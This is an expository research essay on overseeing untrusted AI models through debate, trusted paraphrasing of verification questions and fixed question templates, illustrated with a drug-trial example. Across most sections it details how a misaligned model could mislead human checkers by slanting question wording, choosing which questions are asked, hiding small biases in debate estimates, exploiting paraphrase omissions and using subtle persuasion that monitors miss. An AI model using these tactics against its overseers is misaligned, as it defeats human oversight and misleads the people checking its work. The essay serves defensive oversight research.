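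This approach also needs results that can tolerate some wrong answers. If a result depends on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation of this general type. Majority votes over rephrased questions might make results more tolerant of error, and Chen and colleagues call for experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

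### When the person is wrong

All three designs treat the human oracle's answer as the truth. In the proofs, a model is lying if it misreports what a person would say, so a model can cheat without lying. Suppose A words a question about a sound caffeine study so that three quarters of people wrongly call the study flawed, and A correctly predicts that they will. If B objects, the raters give the answer A predicted, and A wins.

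In a debate that lets both models write freely, B could explain the trick to the raters. That might work, but the proofs don't cover it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where the oracle answers some questions wrongly as an open problem.

Chen and colleagues' tolerance for wrong answers covers part of this problem, but human mistakes use up some of that tolerance. Suppose ε is 0.05 and people are wrong on 3% of the questions. The prover may need to falsify only slightly more than 2% of the answers to exceed ε. Forty random checks would miss that about 45% of the time, and the verifier would need 100 to bring the risk back to about 13%. If people are wrong on more than 5% of the questions, the guarantee fails even with an honest prover. The design is safest where the prover can't choose the questions, because it might otherwise look for ones that people get wrong.

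### The questions people normally get and the questions debaters produce

In a 2025 post, UK AISI suggests a way to run a debate when people make systematic errors and nobody knows where. It assumes that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob can choose a test that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ, and can replace the oracle's answer to any marked question. UK AISI calls this power *Bob rejection*.

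If human errors are that rare, Bob can mark and correct all of them. But Bob can also mark questions that people answer correctly, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of wrong answers of the permitted size. Irving, who wrote the post, says this holds for debaters with unlimited computing power but is less sure about realistic ones. Bob rejection changes the answers but leaves the questions as the debaters wrote them.

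The rule depends heavily on the choice of μ. It could be a *natural distribution*, such as the questions people normally receive, or the *induced distribution*, meaning the questions that reach people once the debaters have learned to play well. The two may be very different, because trained debaters may mostly ask the kinds of question that people get wrong. A low error rate in ordinary use would then be weak evidence that the debate is safe.

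With a natural distribution, Bob rejection may be too powerful to be useful. A commenter on the post gives the example of a debate about whether a particular program will ever stop running. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob could replace every one of them. Similarly, questions about one drug trial are a tiny fraction of the questions people normally receive. Bob could overturn every human answer about the trial, and true claims about it would lose as well as false ones.

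The induced distribution avoids this, because questions about the trial would make up a large share of the debate about it. Overseers can also observe this distribution by recording what the trained debaters ask. But they would then have to rely on the assumption most in doubt, that people are rarely wrong on the questions strong models have learned to ask them.

Bob's test would also be far too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. UK AISI works around this by saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate. The copy, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question, and the overseers reset it every time so that its decisions stay consistent. They also try Cliff on questions drawn from μ to make sure it doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, which could be very hard.

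It is unclear how overseers should set ε. Another comment points out that many questions have no known correct answer to compare with the person's. A reply suggests comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take longer. It also suggests raising ε until the debates stop making progress and then lowering it a little. This second method would set ε near the highest value at which debates still make progress, which may be well below people's actual error rate.

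### Winning honestly and still choosing what the judge learns

A debate can reach the right verdict through true statements and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, while choosing evidence that hints that neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge would reach the correct verdict but might also come away with a belief about maintenance that nobody had checked.

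They call this *task-admissible latent optimisation*. Let Φ (phi) measure how well a debater does at its official task, which is to win, and let Ψ (psi) measure some other effect of the debate. The debater considers only strategies whose expected Φ is at least some threshold γ (gamma). Among these, it chooses the one that maximises the expected value of

Φ + λΨ

where λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to the other effect. This is possible whenever there are several ways to win that leave the judge with different information.

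Holland and colleagues analyse a dishonest strategy in doubly-efficient debate. A is supposed to report an honest probability estimate in each of T rounds, but instead raises every estimate by a small amount Δ if a hidden hypothesis is true and lowers it by Δ if the hypothesis is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is defined as in the original protocol, an honest opponent will almost never find an estimate far enough off to challenge. The chance that A wins stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the agreed procedure ends in a yes.

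These small biases add up over the debate. The information in the judge's record about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record contains nearly all the information there is about it. With K = 1, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million rounds. The theorem leaves out a constant, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that a debate of a few dozen rounds would reveal little through these biases.

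Holland and colleagues proved this result but did not test it on people. It concerns information that somebody could extract from the record, whether or not the judge notices it. A debater that chooses between whole pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example, could presumably convey much more per round than one that adjusts probabilities by less than a thousandth.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a persistent drift as well as a single bad estimate. The verifier averages A's errors over the last W rounds, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, so random errors tend to cancel out and a constant bias remains. The check can detect a bias of about 1/(d√W). With W = 256, this is 1/(16d), roughly where the single-round check stops working. A debater whose constant bias is at least the detectable size wins at most 1 time in 150,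 while an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 3 times in 5.

A longer window catches smaller biases but gives the verifier more work. The guarantee covers only the kind of disclosure that Holland and colleagues studied. A bias that switched direction in a prearranged pattern would probably average out and escape the check. The check also needs a correct probability to compare with each estimate. For the bridge, the verifier would need to know which of many true facts an impartial debater would have mentioned, and there is no comparable standard for that.

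## The case for a trusted paraphrase of each question

In the debate designs above, the person reads each question largely as a strong model worded it. If that model has learned which phrasings get a yes, it can use them. The smallest change that addresses this is to have a trusted model paraphrase each question before the person sees it, while the strong model still decides what to ask.

### How the rewriting would work

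A workable version might have five steps:

1. The untrusted model writes a verification question.
2. The trusted model receives that question, without the untrusted model's answer or the rest of its argument.
3. The trusted model rewrites the question. Its instructions tell it to keep every number, name, date, condition and negation, along with small words such as "only" and "at least". They tell it to drop praise, emphasis, appeals to authority and hints about the expected answer.
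4. A second copy of the trusted model compares the two versions and looks for any possible set of facts that would give them different correct answers.
5. If it finds none, the person gets the paraphrase. Otherwise the rewriter tries again, and after several failures the question goes back to the untrusted model, which has to write it more plainly.

Withholding the argument in step 2 protects the rewriter from text meant to influence it, but without the argument the rewriter can't always tell persuasive wording from fact. In the drug trial, the word "standard" in "standard 30-day run-in" could be there only to make the run-in sound acceptable, or it could mean that the trial's protocol required the run-in.

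Existing tools do something close to the middle steps. In *Proactive Defense* (2025), a system for countering persuasive writing, one model lists the fallacies in a text and another rewrites the text to correct them while keeping all the information. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses an AI judge to check that rewrites of biased Wikipedia sentences fix a specific fault and preserve the facts. Before the judge sees a rewrite, software rejects any that is more than 98% similar to the original, so that a rewriter can't succeed by copying. That rule would need changing here, because a plain question may need no rewriting.

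The overseers also have to decide what to do with a question that never passes the comparison. If they drop it, an untrusted model can avoid a check by writing a question that can't be paraphrased. If they show the human checker the original, the model can use the same tactic to get its own wording through. Counting the question as a failed check prevents both, but it penalises an honest model when the rewriter paraphrases badly.

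The procedure adds little work, since the rewriter and the comparer each handle a sentence or two, while the person may spend several minutes on an answer. It also takes little skill. In the code-review example, a weak model could reword the question about the library version without understanding the program.

Paraphrasing might defeat tricks that nobody has identified. Suppose an untrusted model has learned over thousands of questions that an odd phrase makes checkers more likely to answer yes. The rewriter can remove that effect by changing the phrase, without knowing it was a trick. This argument rests on reasoning alone, and it is weaker if the untrusted model can predict the rewrite.

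### What paraphrasing should stop

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) includes paraphrasing among the safeguards for a company whose staff work with an AI system that may be trying to manipulate them. The paper presents a framework for building *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low.

They expect paraphrasing to work best against influence that comes from presentation, such as appeals to emotion or to cognitive biases. They expect it to do very little against deception, offers of reward or apparently sound arguments, because those work mainly through what a message means. Their definition of deception includes leaving out contrary evidence, so they would not expect a paraphrase to help with the missing patients in the drug trial. They suggest guarding against deception by having a second AI system question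 the first about its claims before a person sees them.

This is only an expectation, though it matches the earlier division between steering by wording and steering by content. Dassanayake and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown experimentally that their safeguards work. To test a safeguard, they suggest training a stand-in model to manipulate, having people work with it on realistic tasks, and counting how often the manipulation succeeds with the safeguard in place. For verification questions, the obvious test would compare people's error rates on a misleading model's own questions and on paraphrases of them. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

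The closest tests used AI models instead of people. *ToolTweak* (2025) studied how AI agents choose between software tools. Paraphrasing the tools' descriptions made promotional wording less effective, but it helped less when someone had optimised the wording to attract the agent.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether rewording affects a judge's ability to find an error. A strong model reworded the faulty step in each of 285 records of AI reasoning, and two other models tried to identify that step. GPT-4.1 was right on 61.1% of the originals and 62.5% of the reworded versions. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 58.6% to 58.9%. Neither change was statistically detectable. Rewording didn't hide the errors, which supports the proposal, but it didn't make them easier to find. Nobody had worded the original steps to mislead, so the rewording may have had little steering to remove.

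### Whether the rewrites are neutral

Language models can make a text more persuasive by rewriting it. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve argumentative texts, including student essays. Models judged the rewrites more persuasive than the originals in almost every case. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the rewrite 79% of the time on average.

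The task was to improve the arguments, so this doesn't show that a rewriter with neutral instructions would add persuasion. But it does suggest that asking a rewriter to "make this question clearer" would be risky. The rewrites also tended to be slightly more neutral in tone even as their rated persuasiveness rose, so a neutral tone is poor evidence that a text is no longer persuasive. Huber and Niklaus didn't test whether the rewrites changed readers' minds.

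Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, used narrower instructions to build Persuaficial, a collection of AI-written persuasive texts. They told four models to paraphrase persuasive passages while strictly preserving the meaning and the level of persuasion. AI detectors of persuasion then did almost as well on the English paraphrases as on the originals, with an average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, only 0.67% lower. Rewording alone evidently doesn't remove persuasion, so the paraphrasing model has to be told to remove it.

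When Modzelewski and colleagues asked instead for persuasion that was subtler and harder to detect, the score fell by 20.42%. A comparer that finds no slant in a paraphrase may therefore have missed it. The result is also a reason not to rewrite only the messages that a monitoring model has flagged, an option that Dassanayake and colleagues allow. An untrusted model could keep its questions subtle enough to avoid being flagged, so paraphrasing all of them is safer. Subtle persuasion may also have less effect on readers, which Modzelewski and colleagues didn't measure.

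Neutralising biased text is closer to the rewriter's job. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), models told to make only minimal edits typically removed the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but also made many other changes. Crowdworkers still preferred the models' versions to the editors' for both fluency and bias reduction. A person asked to approve a paraphrase might likewise accept one that reads well but changes the question too much.

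Newer and smaller models can do some of this work, which is encouraging for a procedure that has to rely on a weak model. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to neutralise text, and tested it on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples. The model was better than the alternatives at reducing bias and at leaving unbiased text alone, with some trade-off in how precisely it edited individual phrases.

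### Whether the rewrites keep the meaning

Models can paraphrase short, ordinary sentences very faithfully. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), two people checked a model's paraphrases of 100 sentences in each of three languages for meaning and naturalness. Neither found fault with 99 of the English paraphrases, 87 of the Russian and 63 of the Serbian. An overseer has less to worry about in English than in Serbian, although some of the faults may have concerned only naturalness.

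The Persuaficial texts did less well. Two annotators both accepted 88.2% of the 400 texts they checked, and most of the rejected ones contained minor factual deviations. The 400 included free compositions as well as paraphrases, so the remaining 11.8% is not an error rate for paraphrasing. In a separate step, models condensed passages into plain statements, and one typical error turned the demand "Introduce the law!" into a prediction, "The law will be introduced." A rewriter told to remove emphasis could easily make the same mistake.

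A model can change more in a longer text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when the instructions called for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the students. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

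That edit swapped the two sides of a comparison. If a rewriter did the same to a question about which group had the lower mortality, it would reverse the correct answer. The models in this experiment also had an expert's comments on each essay. When they edited without those comments, they changed the emotional tone even more.

The comparer can make mistakes too. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model argue for a position on a five-point scale and another copy identify the position from the argument. With the default instructions, none of nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time across 112 debate topics. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" almost every time but "agree" only about 15% of the time. Writing a whole argument leaves far more room for drift than rewording a question, but an exploratory comparison with human readers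 suggested that some of the drift came from the reading, which a comparer also has to do. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work, and letting it reason for longer, raised its overall recovery rate from 59.3% to 77.5%.

A paraphrase can be accurate and still be unusable. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a quiz question asking which two terms describe weather. One answer option was "wind direction and amount of erosion", and the paraphrase was "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the paraphrase no longer offers two terms. A checker who has documents to consult could have a similar problem. For example, if the trial file has a table headed "Run-in exclusions" and the paraphrase uses the phrase "patients removed early", the checker may not find the table.

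### Losing the word "only"

A single missing word can spoil the exposing question for the drug trial:

> Were deaths before day 30 left out of the treated group only?

A rewriter trying to be concise might write:

> Were deaths before day 30 left out of the treated group?

The correct answer to both questions is yes. But the second yes looks harmless, because a fair rule that left out early deaths in both groups would also produce it. The person has looked in the right part of the file and missed the problem.

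The same slip can hurt an honest model. Suppose its run-in did apply to both groups. The correct answer is then no to the original question, which clears the model, but yes to the paraphrase, so a procedure that treats no as the passing answer will record a failed check.

A comparer that answered both questions about the actual trial would miss the change, since both answers would be yes. It has to consider a different trial, one whose analysis left out early deaths in both groups, to find that the answers can differ. A simpler safeguard would be an ordinary program that rejects any paraphrase that drops a word such as "only", "not" or "both" from the original question. But it would also reject some good paraphrases, such as "Did the analysis leave out early deaths among treated patients but keep them among the controls?"

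### Asking several versions and taking the majority

Taking the majority answer over several rephrasings, as Chen and colleagues suggest, works when the error depends on the wording. Suppose the trusted model turns the full exposing question into three versions, and a different person answers each:

- Did the analysis leave out deaths before day 30 among treated patients but keep them among the controls?
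- Is the treated group the only one from which the analysis removed deaths before day 30?
- Is it wrong to say that the analysis also removed deaths before day 30 from the control group?

The correct answer to all three is yes. The third is badly worded, and a hurried reader could easily say no, meaning that the analysis did not remove those deaths. The other two people still produce a majority for yes. If each version gets a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

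3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%.

Now suppose the trusted model writes three versions of the untrusted model's question instead. Each version gives the same death counts after a 30-day run-in and asks whether the drug lowered mortality. All three people wrongly assume that the run-in applied to both groups, so they all say yes and the vote is wrong. When people make the same mistake on every version, a 10% error rate stays at 10% however many versions they answer.

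Real errors would probably be a mixture of shared and independent ones. If people share a mistake on 4% of questions and otherwise err independently, with the overall error rate still at 10%, a majority of three is wrong about 5% of the time. More paraphrases could bring that closer to 4% but not below it.

Experiments with AI models suggest that shared errors can be a large part of all errors. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models gave 16 responses to each question, and the majority was right 78.4% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the 16 responses included the correct answer only 43% of the time. Using different models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best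 single model scored 90.5%.

Neither study used paraphrases or human respondents, and people's mistakes may be more varied. An untrusted model, though, would look for questions that mislead nearly everybody. Overseers can use split votes to find questions to recheck, but a question that misleads everyone produces no split.

### What rewriting errors cost an honest model

Rewriting also adds errors of its own, and these add up over many checks. Suppose 2% of rewritten questions get a wrong answer, through meaning loss or confusing wording, and people otherwise answer correctly. If the overseers put 40 randomly chosen questions to people and reject the result when any check fails, an honest model passes with probability

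0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

and they reject its work more than half the time.

The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate for people answering rewritten verification questions. The nearest figures come from *SecJev* (2026), in which models of four sizes answered 1,400 computer-security questions and a paraphrase of each. Depending on the model, 15 to 38 answers (about 1% to 3%) went from right to wrong. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because other answers went from wrong to right. Those gains wouldn't help an honest model under a strict rule, because one new mistake is enough to reject it. An honest model would pass 40 checks about 65% of the time at *SecJev*'s lowest rate and about 33% of the time at its highest.

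The error rate could be much higher. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models had seen the original questions in training, which wouldn't affect a human checker. With a 6% error rate, an honest model would pass all 40 checks only about 8% of the time.

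The natural reply is to let a few checks fail. Chen and colleagues argue that a result isn't very meaningful if changing a small number of human answers would overturn it, because people make mistakes. The table compares an honest model with a dishonest one that has falsified 5% of the answers on its list. If every rewritten question has a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer, the dishonest model fails each check with probability 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.8%.

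| Rule | Honest model passes | Dishonest model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 checks, none may fail | 45% | 6% |
| 40 checks, up to 2 may fail | 95% | 48% |
| 150 checks, up to 6 may fail | 97% | 11% |

Just relaxing the rule lets the dishonest model pass about half the time. Treating the honest model fairly while still catching most cheating takes nearly four times as many human answers.

Majority voting could do about as well with slightly fewer answers, since three paraphrases for each of 40 checks would require 120. If the rewriting errors were independent, an honest model would pass about 95% of the time under the strict rule, and the dishonest one about 12%. But one trusted model would normally write all three versions, and if it drops "only" from one, it may well drop it from the others. If it made the same mistakes in every version, the honest model's chance of passing would fall back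 to 45%. A pass threshold doesn't depend on errors being independent across versions.

A threshold is unsuitable, however, when every step of a justification has to be right, as in the drug trial. If the procedure allows two failed checks, one of them could be the check that exposes the bad exclusion rule. For such cases, overseers could keep the strict rule but have a second person review each failure, using both wordings and the trial file. At a 2% error rate, an honest model would need fewer than one review per 40 checks on average. The reviewer would be exposed to the untrusted model's wording, but only for a few questions and with a plain version beside it. Review can't catch a flaw that a paraphrase has hidden, because that check passes and nobody reviews it.

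## The case for putting every question into a fixed form

When a trusted model paraphrases an untrusted model's question, some of the original wording can survive. A fixed form prevents this because the checker sees only questions from a list that the overseers wrote in advance.

Let F be that list, and let c be a rule that matches any freely worded question x with one entry, c(x). The person sees c(x) and never x. The form is canonical if

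c(x) = c(x′) whenever x and x′ have the same meaning.

A fixed form turns "Did fewer treated patients die?" and "Was mortality lower in the treated group?" into the same sentence before the human checker sees them, so the untrusted model gains nothing by choosing between them. A paraphraser could turn them into different sentences, and an untrusted model that could predict the paraphraser's output could look for an original whose paraphrase worked in its favor.

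The definition also allows only one wording of each fact, so the list can include "Mortality was lower in the treated group" or "Mortality was higher in the control group", but not both. The chosen wording may be slanted, as "forbid" and "not allow" are, but the slant is the same every time.

### The drug trial in a template

A template for comparing two groups might look like this:

> Claim: [outcome] was less common in the treated group than in the control group among [patients counted].
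>
> Evidence shown: for each group, the number of patients counted and the number who had that outcome.
>
> Answer: true, false or cannot tell.

The overseers write a list of permitted terms for each slot in square brackets, and an ordinary program copies the numbers from the trial file. If the untrusted model picks "mortality" and "patients in the final analysis", the person reads:

> Claim: mortality was lower in the treated group than in the control group among patients in the final analysis.
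>
> Evidence shown: treated group, 35 of 175; control group, 60 of 200.
>
> Answer: true, false or cannot tell.

The person can now reply that the figures don't settle the matter, but the correct answer is still "true".

A trusted model could fill in the slots by translating the untrusted model's free-form question. But it might pick the wrong term, or the untrusted model's clever wording might push it towards a term that suits the untrusted model. Alternatively, the untrusted model could fill in the slots itself while a program rejects any term that isn't on the list. A weak model then can't garble the question, because no model rewrites it.

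### Counting the choices that remain

Suppose there are 8 templates with two slots each, and 50 permitted terms for each slot. The author of a question can then send

8 × 50 × 50 = 20,000

different questions. Choosing one of them takes about 14 bits, where a bit is one choice between two equally likely options. Free sentences offer a practically unlimited choice. Even a message of two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 100 million possibilities.

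The total grows quickly if the author controls anything else on the page.

| What the author can choose | Possible questions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A template and two terms | 20,000 | 14 |
| A template, two terms and which of 1,000 pages to show as evidence | 20 million | 24 |
| A template, two terms and four counts between 0 and 200 | About 33 trillion | 45 |
| A template, two terms and a note of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 147 |

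Most of the ten-word notes would be nonsense, so the last row overstates the number of useful choices. Even so, adding one free-text box would undo most of the template's benefit.

A few choices can be enough to mislead. The permitted terms for "patients counted" might also include "all patients enrolled". With that term, the program would show 60 deaths out of 200 in both groups, and the correct answer would be "false". The two questions differ in one slot, so the untrusted model can hide the flaw with only one of its 14 bits.

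The overseers could require every claim about the final analysis to come with the same claim about all enrolled patients. That would catch this flaw, but only because the designers had thought of it. If the hospital had instead recorded deaths less carefully in the treated group, and no template mentioned record-keeping, nobody could ask the question that would expose the problem.

### Showing people only small, vetted inputs

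The idea of protecting people by limiting what they read goes back to Paul Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*. Christiano worried about what he calls an attack, a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might convince somebody to sabotage the project they are working on. Asking ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because the argument would convince all ten.

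*Security amplification* means combining many cooperative people or AI agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano hopes to do this by splitting a large question into pieces, each simpler than the simplest successful attack. He splits the question through *meta-execution*, in which each participant sees a short message with placeholders that stand for other messages, and can pass those on without opening them. One such message, much like a template with one slot, might be "When did [a] happen?" It could come up while the group works out whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

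Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person picking questions at random would come up with Q. A contrived question has a low probability and so a high complexity. If µ gave equal probability to each of the 20,000 questions above, each would have a complexity of about 14 bits. Christiano is sure that a better definition exists.

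His splitting argument depends on each piece revealing little about the question it came from. If each question splits into N pieces, he wants no possible parent question to have a probability above 1 in 2N. With 16 pieces that limit is 1 in 32, so each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

The overseers could also search for attacks in advance. Christiano estimates that one person generating a test question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about 2 million. He suspects that with some deliberate effort they would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by sampling at random. He therefore thinks it would be easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He feels "pretty safe" relying on that many questions to contain none, and "pretty unsafe" at around 10³⁰. These are his intuitions,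 and no experiment supports either number.

By that measure, the list of 20,000 is small. At 30 seconds each, one person could read them all in about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. The version with a ten-word note far exceeds even the higher number. But a question can pass this test and still mislead. Someone who reads the drug-trial template and truthfully answers "true" is still cooperating, so the question isn't an attack in Christiano's sense.

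### Whether small inputs are too poor for hard tasks

Later discussion called this arrangement *low-bandwidth oversight*, because the overseer handles only inputs from a finite set, so a large table of recorded answers could in principle replace the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read whatever fits into the time allowed, perhaps 15 minutes or a day.

Such a table might not contain enough knowledge. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, gave the example of translation. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence but may be unable to break that skill into steps, so a group whose members each see only a few words will translate badly. Christiano accepts this, and expects his procedure to produce an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the billion most common questions and may have to look up French words in a dictionary. He hopes that enough of these overseers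 working together could still reason about anything, and could learn missing skills from outside sources, including human experts. He concedes that outside sources bring back some of the risk.

Wei Dai replied that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice when a sentence is ambiguous, so overseers who see only fragments would take what they read too literally. He also thought outside sources pose the same dilemma, because reading them in large pieces invites attacks and reading them in small pieces loses information. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own, but still found the general approach plausible.

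Small inputs from a human checker may be enough when someone else does the hard part. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters argued about the contents of a picture, supporting each claim with a simpler one until the judge could settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. After three rounds, he believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are little evidence, but the game resembles verification questions, where the untrusted model does the translation or statistics and the person only has to check a step.

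But some flaws are hard to see in any single step. A translation can get the tone of a letter wrong even if every phrase is right. In the drug trial, a person looking through the file might notice the missing patients without being asked about them. The template makes this much less likely, although the 175 beside the 200 is still a hint.

### What happens when fact-checkers tidy up claims

No published experiment seems to have tested human checkers on verification questions put into a fixed form. The closest practical experience comes from fact-checking, where models turn untidy text into claims that a checker can judge separately. Those claims are free text, so this is evidence about the translation step but not about a fixed list.

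One version of the job is *claim normalisation*. *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a fact-checking competition, defines it as turning informal social media posts into concise, self-contained and verifiable statements that keep all the facts and drop opinion and repetition. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which a system decides which claims are worth checking, normalises them, looks for evidence and gives a verdict.

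The competition covered 20 languages and scored entries by METEOR, which compares a model's claim with one written by a human fact-checker. Sharma, Suneesh and colleagues (2025), in *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters that came third in English, scoring 41.16 out of 100. It scored 15.21 in Marathi. A faithful claim in different words can lose points, so these scores aren't accuracy rates. But differences in wording matter for a canonical form, since two translators would have to arrive at exactly the same entry. The scores may also overstate the models' ability, as *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* reports that many test posts closely resembled posts in the training data.

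Sharma and colleagues' model scored higher in English when it first worked through fixed fields (who, what, where, when, why and how). Its score rose from 29.13 to 34.11, and reached 41.16 when the model also saw similar worked examples.

A literal reading can also miss the claim, as one pair in their data shows. A post admired the strength of health workers who carried Covid victims' bodies with one hand. The fact-checkers' version of the claim was that the authorities had planted empty body bags as part of a fake pandemic. Sharma and colleagues treated the two as unrelated and removed the pair from the training data. But the post reads like sarcasm, and the fact-checkers may have understood what it implied. Similarly, a translator that kept only the stated facts of the drug-trial question would lose the hint that the run-in applied to both groups.

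*Decontextualisation* means adding whatever a reader needs to understand a claim outside its original text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four tools for extracting claims from answers written by Microsoft Copilot, running all four on GPT-4o. With Claimify, the paper's own tool, 99.0% of the extracted claims followed from the source, but the claims covered only 87.6% of the checkable details. With VeriScore, 99.2% followed from the source, but the claims covered just 56.1% of the details. A tool can therefore write claims that almost all follow from the source and still leave out the detail that matters.

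Missing context also changed verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on both versions and had a model judge them. With Claimify, the two verdicts differed in 11.5% or 12.5% of cases, depending on the search engine, though some of those cases may be due to differences in the search results. In their example, a tool might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a checker who finds Smith opposing regulation of something else could mark it false.

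Claimify leaves out any sentence whose ambiguity it can't resolve. That is sensible for ordinary fact-checking, but an untrusted model could exploit it by writing the weak step of its justification ambiguously.

*From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that these rewrites can help. Models rewrote sentences from 13,106 articles by the American fact-checker PolitiFact so that each could stand alone. Six models then judged whether claims were true, using either the original sentences or the rewrites. Their scores on Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to true and false claims, were 4 to 7 points higher with the rewrites. Self-contained wording helped these AI judges, and it might help people too.

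People who reviewed 100 of these rewrites found no factual inconsistencies, though their main task was to judge whether each one was self-contained. Finding no errors in 100 rewrites is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, which would be too high for a long series of strict checks. The rewrites also came from the strongest model overall, which had read the whole article, whereas a trusted model would be weaker and might not see the whole justification.

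Weaker models seem to lose content mainly by omission. In *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from reviews of scientific papers, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.707 on F1, a measure that combines correctness and completeness. Two stronger models scored 0.895 and 0.915. The small model's precision was 0.889, which implies it found about 59% of the claims. Prompts matter too, and *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that differences between them had created gaps of up to 0.14 on a similar score. It also requires every person, place or thing named in a sentence to appear in at least one extracted claim. That rule would keep "the treated group" in the exposing question, but it wouldn't protect the word "only".

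### Measuring human error before the questions arrive

A fixed form might let overseers find out in advance how often people answer wrongly. If a strong model can word its questions freely, overseers can only guess what it will ask. With a template, they can take old trials, plant known errors in some of them, and test people on the same sentences they will later read in real work. They can also mix these test cases into real work, where checkers couldn't distinguish them from real questions by their wording. This is all reasoning, since nobody has tried it.

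Putting every question into a fixed form would help debate theorists test their assumptions about human error. UK AISI wants its assumption about the human error rate to be verifiable by experiment, and suggests that overseers may be able to deal separately with errors if they know where they occur. If people keep misreading one template, overseers can reword or remove it.

Measuring the average error rate takes relatively few answers. If people are wrong about 5% of the time, about 450 answers per template would be enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, so eight templates would need about 3,600. But an average error rate of 2% could mean that people occasionally get any question wrong, or that 400 of the 20,000 questions fool everybody. An untrusted model would look for those 400. Testing every question with 30 people would take 600,000 answers, or 20,000 hours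 at two minutes each. Even if all 30 people answered a question correctly, its error rate could still be nearly 10%.

Overseers could reduce the work by recording which questions the untrusted model sends and testing those most heavily. The model could then switch to other questions, so testing would have to continue.

The larger difficulty is that the evidence still varies when the wording is fixed. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models on 1,913 Japanese claims. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and the overall scores did not show this. Accuracy also fell when the models had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. For the four open models, it also fell when they were shown the question and answer the claim came from. Human checkers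 may respond differently, but if they respond similarly, an error rate measured on short tables would be a poor guide to the error rate for the same template with a 90-page file attached.

Advance measurement therefore assumes that each term permitted in a slot means the same thing to everyone, and that the numbers come from a source the untrusted model can't alter. "Patients in the final analysis" violates the first assumption if some checkers take it to mean everybody who finished the trial. The measurement also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones in the amount and kind of evidence shown, and that one question doesn't affect the next. A model that sends 40 questions in a row makes about 570 bits of choices, and it could use the early questions to set up an expectation in the checker's mind. Giving the questions to different people, or shuffling them, would limit this.

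Even if all these conditions held, the measurement would count only wrong answers, and the drug-trial template misleads people who answer it correctly.

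## The case for having the weaker model write the questions itself

If questions are only paraphrased or fitted to a template, the untrusted model still chooses what they are about. It can ask forty questions about the final analysis of the drug trial and none about the patients missing from that analysis. It loses that choice only if the trusted model writes the questions itself.

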